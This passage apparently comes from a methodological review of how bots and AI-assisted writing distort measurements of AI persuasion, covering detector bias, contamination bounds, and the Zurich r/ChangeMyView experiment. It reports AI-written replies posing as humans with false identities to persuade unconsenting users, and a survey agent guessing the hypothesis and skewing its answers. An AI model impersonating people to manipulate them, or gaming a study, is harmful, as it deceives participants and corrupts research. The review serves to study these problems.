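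For English pages alone, Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8%, more than three times Pew Research Center's figure. The choice of pages probably explains part of the gap. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login screens, and 58% of the archive's captures qualified. Pew mentions no minimum length. If none of the excluded pages contained AI text, including them would lower the English estimate to roughly 19%. The correction for missed AI text and differences in how each team extracted and scored the text may explain some of the remaining gap.

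Neither study provides much evidence about online discussion. Most of the pages belong to small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, where Visokay and colleagues found the most AI text. They estimated 27.5% for the sites with the fewest important links to them and 11.6% for the most central ones, and 29.5% for .com addresses but only about 6% for .gov and .edu. Common Crawl probably underrepresents pages that require a login, so it leaves out much of what people say on social networks. An evaluator therefore can't use the finding that a quarter of web pages are AI-written to assume the same of forum replies.

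### Detectors that make more mistakes with some writers

A detector's error rates can differ between groups of writers, especially those writing in different languages, which makes comparisons between communities unreliable. Visokay and colleagues found that a detector called Binoculars caught only 15% of AI text in languages other than English. If AI wrote a fifth of the posts on a Spanish-language forum, a detector with that sensitivity would flag only 3% of all posts, plus any false positives.

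False positive rates also vary between groups of writers. Earlier research found that several detectors were more likely to flag essays by non-native English speakers. Autistic people have also complained that their writing is mistaken for AI's. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) tested this by running a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from communities for autistic people and the rest from general communities with similar kinds of posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autistic communities and 1.5% of the others.

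The posts from the autistic communities were shorter on average, and the detector was more likely to flag short posts. Chambers and Kelley therefore repeated the test on posts cut to exactly 300 words. The rates were 1.7% and 1.2%, so length didn't explain the gap.

The study inferred who was autistic from where people posted, which probably mixed the groups and made the difference between them look smaller than it is. It also couldn't rule out that some of the flagged posts were AI-written. A bigger limitation is the detector, which OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, a much weaker model than today's. The study is evidence that this kind of bias can occur, but it doesn't show how large it is in the detectors researchers use now.

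A difference of half a percentage point in a detector's false positive rate would hardly matter on LinkedIn, where the estimates run to tens of percent, but it matters much more in Reddit's discussion communities, where the highest monthly figure was 1.28%. If nobody in either of two communities used AI, but the detector wrongly flagged 1.7% of posts in one and 1.2% in the other, the first would seem to contain about 40% more AI text. Removing every flagged author from a persuasion test would also remove real people, especially from the groups the detector wrongly flags most often.

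Researchers can reduce the problem by running the detector on a community's posts from before ChatGPT, as Wu and colleagues did for LinkedIn. This doesn't work for communities founded since then. It can also mislead if the membership has changed, because the detector's error rate on the old posts may not apply to current members.

### From texts to counterparts

Even with a perfect text detector, an evaluator couldn't infer how many counterparts are automated from the share of comments written by AI, because some accounts write far more than others. Suppose a forum has 990 human members who each post one comment a week and 10 automated accounts that each post 50. The automated accounts make up 1% of the members but write 500 of the 1,490 comments, or 34%. An evaluator would reach an automated account about 1% of the time by picking members at random, but about a third of the time by replying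 to random comments.

Real data show a similar concentration of posts among a minority of accounts. *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026) describes a labelled collection of Twitter accounts in which bots were 43% of the accounts and wrote 52% of the posts. The collection was not a random sample, so the 43% is not an estimate of the share of Twitter accounts that are bots. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) reports that 4% of agents on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, wrote 51% of the political propaganda posts.

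Real people may also post AI-written text. La Cava and colleagues traced all the comments they flagged on Reddit to about 2% of active users, and the detector typically flagged only 10–40% of what those users wrote. These users are probably people who sometimes use a chatbot rather than accounts run entirely by software, although a bot whose comments often escape the detector would leave the same pattern. Pangram found that AI text was most common on LinkedIn, where people usually post under their own names, which also suggests that real people are posting it. If all 990 people in the example had a chatbot rewrite their comments, a detector could flag every comment on the forum even though 99% of the members were human.

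The share of AI-written text is therefore most useful for judging human comparators, because the evaluator needs text they wrote themselves. It is much less useful for judging targets, whose typical reply, such as "fair point, you've convinced me", is too short to score. An audience that only upvotes leaves no text to examine.

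## How automated counterparts change a measured effect

An evaluator will rarely know exactly how many of a study's counterparts are automated, but fairly simple arithmetic can show how much a result depends on that number. Some results would hold even if 10% of the counterparts were automated, while others could be wrong if only 1% were.

### Automated targets

Suppose a share *p* of the targets is automated, and random assignment gives each group about the same share. The observed effect is then the weighted average introduced earlier:

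observed effect = (1 − *p*) × effect on people + *p* × effect on automated targets.

Suppose 10% of the targets are automated and the argument raises support among people by 8 percentage points. If the automated targets don't react, the observed effect is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 points. If their support rises by 20 points, the observed effect is 7.2 + 0.1 × 20 = 9.2 points. If their support happens to rise by 8 points too, the observed effect equals the effect on people.

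If the automated accounts never react, an evaluator can make up for the lost precision with a larger sample. Detecting 7.2 points as reliably as 8 takes about 23% more participants, because the required number grows by a factor of (8/7.2)².

The formula holds only if both groups have the same share of automated accounts, which random assignment achieves only on average. Suppose that 12% of the accounts in the AI's group are automated, compared with 8% in the other group. Every automated account supports the policy from the start, as do 40% of people, and nobody changes position. Support is then 47.2% in the AI's group and 44.8% in the other, so the study reports an effect of 2.4 points where none exists. With 1,000 accounts in each group, chance will rarely produce such a large imbalance, but it could arise if automated accounts drop out of one group more often. Asking for opinions both before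 and after the argument would expose the false effect in this example, because no account's answer would change.

### AI-written text among the human comparators

Contaminated comparators affect a different quantity, the AI's advantage over human writers. Suppose that a share *q* of the "human" messages is really AI-written and just as persuasive as the messages of the AI under test. The measured human effect then moves towards the AI's effect, and

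measured advantage = (1 − *q*) × true advantage.

In the forum example, the AI's replies had an effect of 12 points and the human writers' replies had an effect of 8, a difference of 4. If a chatbot as effective as the AI had written a quarter of the supposedly human replies, their measured effect would have been 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 12 = 9 points, and the AI's measured advantage would have been 3.

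Studies often find little difference between AI and human persuaders, and correcting for this dilution would still leave the estimated difference small. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared the two directly and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Even if half of the human messages in those studies had been AI-written, which is an extreme assumption, the corrected difference would be only 0.04. However, the upper end of the interval would rise to about 0.19, so a modest AI advantage would be harder to rule out.

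Dilution can't reverse the ranking as long as the hidden AI text is only as persuasive as the AI under test. But hired writers may have access to a better model than the evaluator's. Suppose the tested AI has an effect of 9 points, unaided writers 8, and the writers' chatbot 15. If 30% of the writers' messages come from that chatbot, their average effect is 10.1 points, and the tested AI appears less persuasive than people.

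Automated targets can distort the same comparison in the opposite direction, because language models tend to prefer text written by language models. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had models choose between a human-written and an AI-written description of the same product, research paper or film. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the results. For products, every model chose the AI-written description 26 to 59 percentage points more often than human judges did. People chose GPT-4's product descriptions 36% of the time, while the five models chose them 77% to 95% of the time.

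If 5% of the targets in a comparison of this kind were automated and favoured AI text by 40 points more than people do, the share choosing the AI's text would rise by 2 points. Testing a model that the automated accounts are unlikely to run on probably wouldn't reduce this effect much, because Żatuchin found no clear sign that models prefer their own text to other models' text. The estimated premium was about 2 points, with an interval from −1 to 5, so a small preference remains possible.

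Choosing a product description is very different from changing a political belief, and the models in this experiment, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, are old. The models also chose based only on which description came first for at least 40% of the items in half of the runs that recorded order. Laurito and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, so this effect moved the results towards an even split and can't explain the preference for AI text.

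### Bounds on the effect on people

To correct for automated targets, an evaluator would need to know how strongly they reacted. Without that information, it is still possible to work out the largest and smallest effects on people that fit the data. For a yes/no outcome, the argument can at most move every automated target from no to yes, an effect of +100 points, or every one from yes to no, an effect of −100 points. If *D* is the observed effect, written as a fraction, solving the formula for each extreme shows that the effect on people must lie between

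(*D* − *p*) / (1 − *p*) and (*D* + *p*) / (1 − *p*).

These limits apply a general result from *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992), published in revised form as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995). Horowitz and Manski asked what can be learned when some unknown part of a dataset is wrong, and derived a range for the true share of yes answers in a population. Subtracting one group's range from the other's gives the limits above.

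The method needs only an upper limit on *p*, because any smaller share of errors gives a narrower range that lies inside the range for that limit. The table shows the ranges, in percentage points, for three observed effects.

| Upper limit on *p* | Observed effect 21 | Observed effect 8 | Observed effect 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 to 22 | 7 to 9 | 0 to 2 |
| 5% | 17 to 27 | 3 to 14 | −4 to 6 |
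| 10% | 12 to 34 | −2 to 20 | −10 to 12 |

The 21-point and 1-point effects are the overt and covert results from Velez and colleagues. The values of *p* are hypothetical, and nothing suggests that 5% of their participants were automated. If 5% were, the larger effect would still clearly be positive, but the smaller one could be several times its measured size or even negative. The measured direction of an effect is generally reliable as long as *p* is smaller than the effect.

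These ranges do not include sampling error. The 95% confidence interval for the 21-point effect runs from 16.9 to 24.9 points. With *p* at 5%, applying the lower limit to the bottom of that interval and the upper limit to the top gives a range of about 13 to 31 points. The 1-point effect has an interval of −1.6 to 3.7 points, which widens to about −7 to 9.

The limits are narrower when few participants say yes. In the forum example, 16% of the AI's group and 4% of the group without a reply supported the charge. If 5% of the accounts in each group were automated, those in the second group can't all have said yes, because only 4% of that group did. This lowers the upper limit from 17.9 to 16.8 points.

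Many persuasion studies use ratings from 0 to 100 instead of yes/no questions. For ratings, Horowitz and Manski's approach amounts to assuming that the automated answers were the most extreme ones. With 1,000 ratings per group and at most 5% automated, the evaluator removes the 50 highest ratings from the AI's group and the 50 lowest from the other group. The difference between the remaining averages is the smallest possible effect, and removing the opposite ends gives the largest. Medians are even easier to bound, because the median among the people in a group must lie between the 47.5th and 52.5th percentiles of all the group's ratings, however extreme the automated ratings are.

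All of this assumes that automated accounts only take up places in the sample, so that the people who remain are the population of interest. Horowitz and Manski call this contaminated sampling, as distinct from corrupted sampling, in which the errors may depend on who the person is and what they would have answered.

Corrupted sampling better describes real participants who let a chatbot answer for them. The evaluator wants to know what these people think, but can't infer it from the other participants, because people who use a chatbot may be unusually bored by the subject or unusually easy to persuade. The true share of yes answers in each group can then differ from the observed share by up to *p* in either direction, so the true effect can differ from the measured effect by up to 2*p*. With *p* at 5%, the 21-point effect could be anywhere from 11 to 31 points, and the 1-point effect anywhere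 from −9 to 11. If participants use a chatbot only for written answers and choose their ratings themselves, the ratings are not corrupted and should not count towards *p*.

### Which way language models lean

The worst cases are extreme because they require every automated account to switch sides, sometimes away from the position the AI argued for. Evidence about how language models respond could rule out many of these cases.

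Westwood tested his survey agent for demand effects with two well-known political science experiments. One tests whether people are more willing to support a US military strike on a country if it isn't a democracy. In an earlier replication with human participants, 50% supported a strike on a non-democracy and 41% a strike on a democracy. The agent's figures were 57% and 23%, which exaggerated a real effect by 24.4 points compared with the replication and 22.2 points compared with the original study.

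The agent also guessed the experiment's purpose correctly in 85% of cases when it had read about a democracy and 96% when it had read about a non-democracy. Westwood concludes that it inferred the hypothesis and answered accordingly. It might also have known the published finding from its training data, since the experiment is famous. Its answers were more clear-cut than people's, and it almost never chose the middle option, which about a fifth of people chose. In the second experiment, on attitudes to welfare, the agent exaggerated the effect by only 3 points, so a large demand effect is possible but can't be assumed.

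When agents are rare, even the large exaggeration changes the measured effect only slightly. If 5% of the sample had been agents like Westwood's, the replication would have found a gap of about 10 points instead of 9.

Other research finds errors in both directions. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small language models simulate the 59,508 participants in a climate experiment that tested 11 ways of changing beliefs and behaviour across 62 countries. The simulated answers looked about as realistic as the predictions of two simple statistical models, but the language models missed the true effects by about 9 points on average, compared with a little over 4 for the statistical models.

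When Li and Ji showed the language models examples from similar participants, the simulated answers became more realistic, but most of the effect estimates got worse. An automated respondent can give believable answers to every question and still react to an argument quite differently from a person, so screening a dataset for plausible answers doesn't ensure that the measured effect is right.

Li and Ji also found a weak correlation (0.11) between belief and action among the human participants, compared with 0.39 to 0.75 in one model's simulated answers, depending on the prompt. Many persuasion studies, including the one by Akbulut and colleagues, measure both belief and action. Automated participants like these would make changes in belief appear to lead to changes in behaviour more often than they do.

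This excessive consistency can also inflate an effect reported in standard deviations. According to *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), synthetic respondents' answers agree too closely and cover too narrow a range, so effect sizes estimated from them are too large. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) compared models with people in an experiment on how accurate people think information is. The models reproduced the direction of several human effects, but the sizes of those effects depended on the model.

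In the Reddit study by Chen and colleagues, models differed widely in how easily they were persuaded. By design, half of the replies in the data had changed the original poster's mind. Based on the published error rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies when it played the poster, while GLM-4.7 accepted about a third. When Gemini instead predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer, it judged only about 20% of the replies persuasive. The same model could therefore look gullible or stubborn depending on how an operator set it up.

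Gemini was also bad at telling good arguments from bad ones. Playing the poster, it accepted 84% of the replies that had persuaded the human poster and 75% of those that hadn't. Two persuaders tested on targets like this will mostly look alike to an evaluator.

Differences in style are an exception. Replies that relied only on emotional appeals were rare, but they changed people's minds 42% of the time and the models' answers only 24% of the time on average. Signs of credibility, such as expertise, carried more weight with models than with people. A contaminated sample would therefore understate how well a persuader that relied on emotion works on people, and would probably overstate how well one that cited experts does.

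An evaluator can't safely assume a direction from these studies, but could have several current models take the study and record how far their answers move. If they moved by 0 to 40 points in a study with an observed effect of 21, and *p* were 5%, the effect on people would lie between 20 and 22 points, compared with a worst-case range of 17 to 27. The narrower range holds only if the real automated accounts behave like the models tested, and the Gemini result shows that a different prompt can be enough to change a model's behavior.

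### Dropping participants for what they wrote

Researchers could instead identify the automated participants and remove them from the data. What participants write is often the best evidence for this. Rilla and colleagues compared nine survey agents with 3,242 people and found that open-ended answers distinguished the agents much more clearly than response times or ratings did. But in a test of an AI persuader, much of what participants write is in reply to that AI, after the treatment has begun. The treatment may have influenced how much they wrote and whether they asked a chatbot for help.

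Deleting people on that basis can make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose 1,000 people talk to a persuasive chatbot after reading a warning, and another 1,000 talk to it without one. Half of each group are trusting and change their opinions by 16 points, and the other half are sceptical and change theirs by 4. The warning doesn't affect anyone's opinion, so both groups move by 10 points on average.

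However, the warning makes the sceptics argue back at greater length, and the detector is more likely to flag people who write a lot. Without the warning, it flags 2% of both groups, and the average among those who remain is still 10. With the warning, it flags 2% of the trusting people and 20% of the sceptics. That leaves 490 trusting people who moved by 16 points and 400 sceptics who moved by 4, an average of 10.6, so the warning appears to have made the chatbot more persuasive.

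Removing flagged participants can bias the comparison even when every flag is correct, because the treatment may have changed who gets flagged. For example, if the warning led more sceptics to ask a chatbot for counterarguments, removing everyone who used one would remove more sceptics from the warned group than from the other.

For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (August 2026), Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recruited 1,500 British adults through Prolific to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group received no notice, another saw a label stating that the chatbot was an AI, and the third saw the label together with the chatbot's goal and instructions. Opinions moved by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no notice, 13.1 with the label alone, and 6.3 with the label, goal and instructions.

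Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran Pangram's commercial AI-text detector on each participant's chat messages and written explanation of their view. It flagged 92 people (6.1%) as having written some or all of their text with AI. The share flagged rose from 0.7% of those who wrote fewer than 50 words to 18.7% of those who wrote more than 200. Participants who knew the chatbot's goal wrote slightly more messages than those who received no notice, an average of 3.4 compared with 3.0. Excluding flagged participants could therefore bias a comparison of the two groups, although the difference in messages was small.

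They kept all 1,500 participants in the main analysis and then repeated the tests without those flagged:

| Sample | Participants | Effect of the AI label | Effect of label plus goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,500 | +0.1 | −6.8 |
| Without all flagged participants | 1,408 | +0.1 | −7.2 |
| Without those flagged for chat messages | 1,421 | −0.2 | −7.2 |

Both effects are in points on the 100-point scale, compared with the group that received no notice. The conclusions hold with or without the flagged participants. The slight increase from 6.8 to 7.2 is what the mixture formula predicts if the disclosure had no effect on those participants, since 6.8 / (1 − 0.061) is 7.2. But 92 flagged participants are too few to show that it had no effect on them, and the increase could also come from chance or from the exclusion itself.

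Keeping everyone and applying the worst-case bounds avoids any bias from exclusion, but gives much wider ranges. If the flagged 6.1% were automated accounts, knowing the chatbot's goal reduced its effect on people by 0.7 to 13.7 points, before allowing for chance. If they were real people whose ratings also came from a chatbot, the range would run from a 19-point reduction to a 5.5-point increase. Excluding the flagged participants gives far more precise results, but assumes that they didn't differ much between the groups in ways that affect persuasion.

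Evaluators can exclude participants for anything they did before random assignment without biasing the comparison between groups. Before assigning treatments, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked everyone to write a few sentences about what they would change in the world. They excluded 56 people whose answers made no sense and another 53 who failed two attention checks. Evaluators could also run an AI detector on these early answers, but it would miss people who turn to a chatbot only once the conversation gets difficult.

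### Accounts that react to one another

The formulas above assume that each target's answer depends only on the message that target received. This is reasonable when participants talk to a chatbot in private. But on a forum, one account's reaction can change what other accounts see, which statisticians call interference.

In the forum example, suppose that automated accounts in the AI's group repost its argument, and people in the group that received no reply read it. If support in that group rises from 4% to 7%, the measured effect falls from 12 points to 9, although the AI has persuaded more people. If the reposts reach only people in the AI's group, the measured effect rises instead.

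The worst-case bounds assume that if 5% of accounts are automated, they can distort at most 5% of the answers. The bounds don't account for how a few busy automated accounts can influence what everybody else reads.

Automated accounts may also give similar answers without ever interacting. Models judge arguments in some of the same ways, so accounts that run on similar models are likely to make similar mistakes. Suppose a group of 1,000 contains 50 automated accounts, each equally likely to answer yes or no. If they answer independently, they typically shift the group's result by about 0.35 percentage points in either direction. If all 50 always give the same answer, the typical shift is 2.5 points, about seven times as large. A standard margin of error would then be too small, because it assumes independent answers.

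An evaluator can limit interference by randomly assigning whole threads or communities instead of individual accounts, so that accounts that influence one another mostly receive the same treatment. This makes the effective sample much smaller, because members of the same thread are not independent.

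## Persuasion and impersonation tests among unverified users

The best-known field test of AI persuasion took place on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where people award deltas to replies that shift their views. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there and counted the deltas. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as human commenters. They never published a full paper.

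### How the Zurich experiment worked

The researchers' system collected new posts and dropped any that required knowledge of events after 2023, which the models might lack. It then randomly assigned each remaining post one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models saw only the post. For personalised replies, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. "Community aligned" replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained further on comments that had won deltas.

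For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, and a language model picked one through a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed that reply before a semi-automated account posted it.

| Replies | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval | Compared with human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12–23% | 6.2 times |
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13–25% | 6.7 times |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5–14% | 3.3 times |
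| Human | 2.7% | 2–3% | |

The human rate is the share of direct replies to posts that earned a delta anywhere in the conversation that followed. Random assignment makes the three kinds of AI reply comparable with one another, but not with the human replies, because people chose which posts to answer. The comparison with people also sets the best of 16 AI drafts against every reply people posted, however hastily. To allow for this, the researchers looked at individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The personalised replies did better than 99% of these users, and better than 98% of those among them who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

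A bigger problem is that the analysis leaves out more than half of the 1,061 posts the researchers' accounts replied to, because 583 had since disappeared from the forum. If the three groups were about equal in size, the remaining 478 posts produced about 70 deltas, a combined rate of 15%. If none of the missing posts produced a delta, the rate for all 1,061 would be 6.6%, about two and a half times the human rate.

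The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%, or nearly three times the human rate. These totals may be higher than the abstract's because the researchers wrote the abstract while the experiment was still running. The abstract doesn't state whether the human rate also excludes replies to deleted posts. If it includes them, the comparison may overstate the AI's advantage, because people who delete a post may be less likely to have found a reply convincing.

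### Which counterparts could have been automated

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, report that forum members asked whether the researchers could verify that they had been talking to people. The abstract describes no such check. For the personalised replies, the system read each poster's recent history, which could have helped identify bots, but it used the history only to guess the poster's characteristics.

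The next table shows what the AI's advantage among unaided people would be under different kinds of contamination, given the observed rates for personalised and human replies. All the shares are hypothetical.

| Contamination | AI's true advantage |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7 times |
| 5% of posters are programs that never award deltas | 6.7 times |
| 3% of posters are programs that award deltas to half of all replies | 13.8 times |
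| 5% of posters are programs that award deltas to every AI reply and no human reply | 4.8 times |
| 5% of "human" replies are AI-written and as persuasive as the personalised replies | 9.5 times |
| 20% of "human" replies come from bots that never win deltas | 5.3 times |

Programs that never award deltas lower both rates by the same proportion, so they don't change the ratio. Programs that reward AI and human replies equally often would make the AI's advantage look smaller, but there can't have been many that awarded deltas very readily. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Gemini accepted 75% of the human replies that had failed to persuade the real poster. If more than about 4% of the forum's posters had accepted replies that often, they alone would have pushed the human rate above 2.7%. This limit might not apply to programs that awarded one delta and then ignored all other replies.

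Automated posters could have exaggerated the AI's advantage only if they preferred its replies to human ones. This is plausible, because language models tend to favour AI-written text and weigh signs of credibility more heavily than people do. Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model classify 1,532 of the experiment's comments, and it labelled 75% as appealing to outside sources such as laws or research and 65% as claiming personal experience.

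However, automated posters could account for the whole advantage of the personalised replies only if about 15% of posters were programs that rewarded every AI reply and no human reply. That seems unlikely because La Cava and colleagues flagged very few of the forum's long comments as AI-written, though they didn't measure who wrote the posts. Automated posters probably didn't create the advantage, though they may have changed its size.

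The human baseline could have distorted the ratio in either direction. If some commenters used a good chatbot, the baseline was too high and the AI's real advantage was larger than reported. If moderation bots or spam were included, the baseline was too low. Such comments would have to make up 85% of the baseline to account for the whole advantage of the personalised replies.

The researchers compared their baseline with the year before the experiment and found no significant difference, but people were already using ChatGPT that year. *I understand your perspective* (2026), another study of persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, avoids this problem by using discussions from before 2016, when commenters could not have used language models to write replies. An old baseline would have a different weakness, because the forum's members and their standards for awarding deltas may have changed since then.

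Bystanders don't count directly towards the ratio, although their upvotes can make a reply more prominent. They matter more for the abstract's claim that users "never raised concerns" that AI had written the comments. If some bystanders were bots, the bots' silence isn't evidence of how convincing the AI was.

Human members may also have had suspicions they didn't voice. When the forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025, they assured members that the forum's Rule 3 would not stop them from discussing the fake accounts under that announcement (CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*), evidently expecting members to worry that such comments would break the rules. Members who reported an account privately would have left no public trace for the researchers to find.

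### The accounts that Reddit hid

Reddit's spam filters shadowbanned 21 of the experiment's 34 accounts, as 404 Media reported in *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. A shadowban hides an account's comments from other users without notifying its owner. That leaves 13 accounts, the same number the moderators listed as still active.

A poster can't award a delta to a comment they never see. If the researchers counted hidden comments as failures, they underestimated how often the AI persuaded people who read its replies. For example, if Reddit had hidden a third of the 478 replies, the 70 or so deltas would have come from about 320 visible replies, a rate of 22% instead of 15%. If the researchers left hidden comments out, their result describes only comments that got past the filters. The abstract doesn't mention the shadowbans, so readers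 can't tell whether hidden comments were counted as failures or left out.

The 13 surviving accounts probably won most of the deltas. Jaidka and Ahmed cite public totals of 6 to 12 deltas per account. At that rate, all 34 accounts would have won at least 204, well over the reported 137, while 13 accounts would have won 78 to 156.

Whether to count comments hidden by filters as failures depends on the research question. A psychologist measuring how persuasive the arguments were should exclude them, because nobody read them. An evaluator estimating what a real influence campaign could achieve should count them as failures, because a campaign would face the same filters.

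The shadowbans also weaken the abstract's suggestion that networks of AI accounts could blend seamlessly into online communities. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had detected "many of these fake accounts" (Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*). But Reddit didn't know about the experiment until it was over, so it apparently hadn't realised what the accounts were for.

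### Why nobody is likely to repeat it

The people who received the replies had not agreed to take part in an experiment, although the instructions to the profiling model stated that users had given informed consent. The forum bans undisclosed AI, and the accounts used false identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee had given the researchers non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The lead researcher later received a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish.

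As a result, outsiders can't recheck most of the analysis. Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the AI's comments, but Jaidka and Ahmed note that it doesn't show which comments were generic, personalised or community-aligned. The ethics committee now intends to coordinate with online communities before such studies. This would give members a say, but if moderators announced AI accounts in advance, members might become more suspicious of every reply, including those written by people.

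### Replies to archived posts

The moderators of r/ChangeMyView contrasted the Zurich experiment with an OpenAI test that they considered more ethical. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that OpenAI used the forum's content to test how persuasive its models were. According to the moderators, OpenAI worked from a downloaded copy, so it did not experiment on the forum's members.

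Using archived discussions can avoid the risk that the human replies used for comparison were written with AI, if the discussions are old enough. But the person who wrote the original post isn't there to read a new reply, so someone else has to judge it. Judges recruited online may be automated or AI-assisted, just like survey participants. Even an unaided human judge may never have held the view in question, and can then only say whether the argument seems convincing.

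A language model could judge the replies instead, but the results of Chen and colleagues suggest it would be a poor substitute for the original poster. The models being tested may also have been trained on the old discussions. OpenAI has an agreement to train on Reddit content, so its models could have learned which arguments won deltas on the posts used in the test.

### Awards from apparent humans and labelled bots

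Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, tested a milder kind of influence on Reddit users. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they gave symbolic awards, each costing $1, to users in 12 large communities. Some awards came from accounts designed to look human, and others with a message that began "I'm a bot, beep boop".

The message either praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that they had won a lottery. The study had nine groups, including a control group that received no award, and 2,442 observations.

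Award recipients were more likely to send a private reply to an apparent human than to a bot, but the awards did not make them post more. People who won a bot's lottery posted less over the next 12 hours than the control group (p = 0.027). This last result is weak evidence because the team reported unadjusted figures, although it had planned to adjust for multiple comparisons.

Software gave out the awards from both kinds of account, so none of the "humans" was a person acting alone. This suited the study, which tested how the giver's apparent identity affects people, because the accounts differed mainly in how they presented themselves. It would ruin a comparison between human and AI persuaders.

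A weaker point is that Oda and colleagues describe no check that the recipients were human. They chose relatively inexperienced users, with accounts at least 30 days old and between 10 and 499 comments, and many recently created bots would fit that profile. But even if 10% of recipients were bots that ignored the awards, the effects on people would be only about 11% larger than the measured ones, so bots are unlikely to have hidden a large effect.

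Reddit also shadowbanned two of the apparent human accounts six months after the awards began. If this hid any of their awards or messages, it would have made apparent humans look less influential than they were, without affecting the bot's results.

### Tests of passing as human

An AI in a persuasion test may pose as a person to win an argument, whereas a Turing test measures how well an AI can pass as a person. In the standard version, a human interrogator chats with a person and a machine at the same time, knowing that one is a machine, and then decides which is the person.

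*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) found that interrogators mistook each of three AI systems for the human at least half the time when the systems had suitable prompts. The conversations lasted five minutes, or 15 in a separate replication, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*.

An impersonation test compares the AI with a person, called the human witness. If the witness secretly uses a chatbot, the interrogator has to choose between two machines. Suppose that interrogators can identify an unaided person 70% of the time, but 30% of witnesses use a chatbot that sounds just like the AI under test. Interrogators will be right in only half of those cases, so their overall accuracy falls to 64%. Secret chatbot use by witnesses therefore moves the result towards 50%, the level at which the machine passes.

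Some of Jones and Bergen's interrogators did worse than chance, which could happen if some human witnesses used an ordinary chatbot to write their replies. The AI under test has a prompt that helps it sound like a person, while the witness's chatbot probably doesn't. Suppose interrogators are right half the time when the witness is unaided, but mistake the machine for the human 90% of the time when the witness pastes in ordinary chatbot prose. If 20% of witnesses do this, accuracy falls from 50% to 42%, and interrogators judge the machine to be the human 58% of the time.

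Witnesses have more opportunity to use a chatbot when the conversation has no time limit. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes a test without a time limit, run in Finnish in May 2026. Thirty-six people took part remotely, each as both interrogator and witness, in games that lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen expected participants to recognise ChatGPT 5.2 more often than chance, because models are trained on less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal language. But 17 final judgements were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

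Of the 66 people who registered, 83% said they used language models at least monthly. The study's methods section describes no check on whether witnesses used one during the game. This could affect the finding that participants were wrong more often than right when they judged by language. They tended to treat colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, and the model could imitate it. A witness who pasted in formal chatbot text would have caused the same error, because the model's slang would have sounded more human than the witness's answer. There is no direct evidence that anyone did this.

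The sample is also small for a claim that the model passed. Segersven and Henttonen counted a result as a pass if it didn't differ significantly from chance. With 36 games, the 95% confidence interval still allows correct judgements to outnumber wrong ones by about 36 percentage points.

Interrogators may use AI too, and testing AI interrogators openly is one way to find out how much this matters. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), both people and GPT-5 judged answers written by people and by GPT-5. The 1,920 human interrogators in this comparison came from Prolific, so a few may have asked a chatbot for help. An evaluator can use the known AI judgements to estimate how much hidden AI judgements would change the result, at least if they come from a similar model.

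A standard Turing test also differs from a forum in that interrogators know exactly one of their two counterparts is a machine. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) removes this clue by placing people and AI agents in chat rooms without telling them how many of each are present. At the end, every participant, including the AI agents, has to identify the humans. This is closer to r/ChangeMyView, but participants still know to look for machines. Forum members who come to argue about politics have less reason to look, so an AI that fails a Turing test could still go unnoticed among them.

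## Clicks, likes and votes as evidence of influence

Some field measures of influence involve no conversation. Researchers send a link, study a post or show two answers side by side, and count how many people click, like or vote. These counts are easy to collect, often without people knowing they are being measured, but software can produce a click as easily as a person can.

### Phishing links that software opens

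Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. To measure how well they work, researchers send harmless imitations with a unique link for each recipient, and a server records which links are opened.

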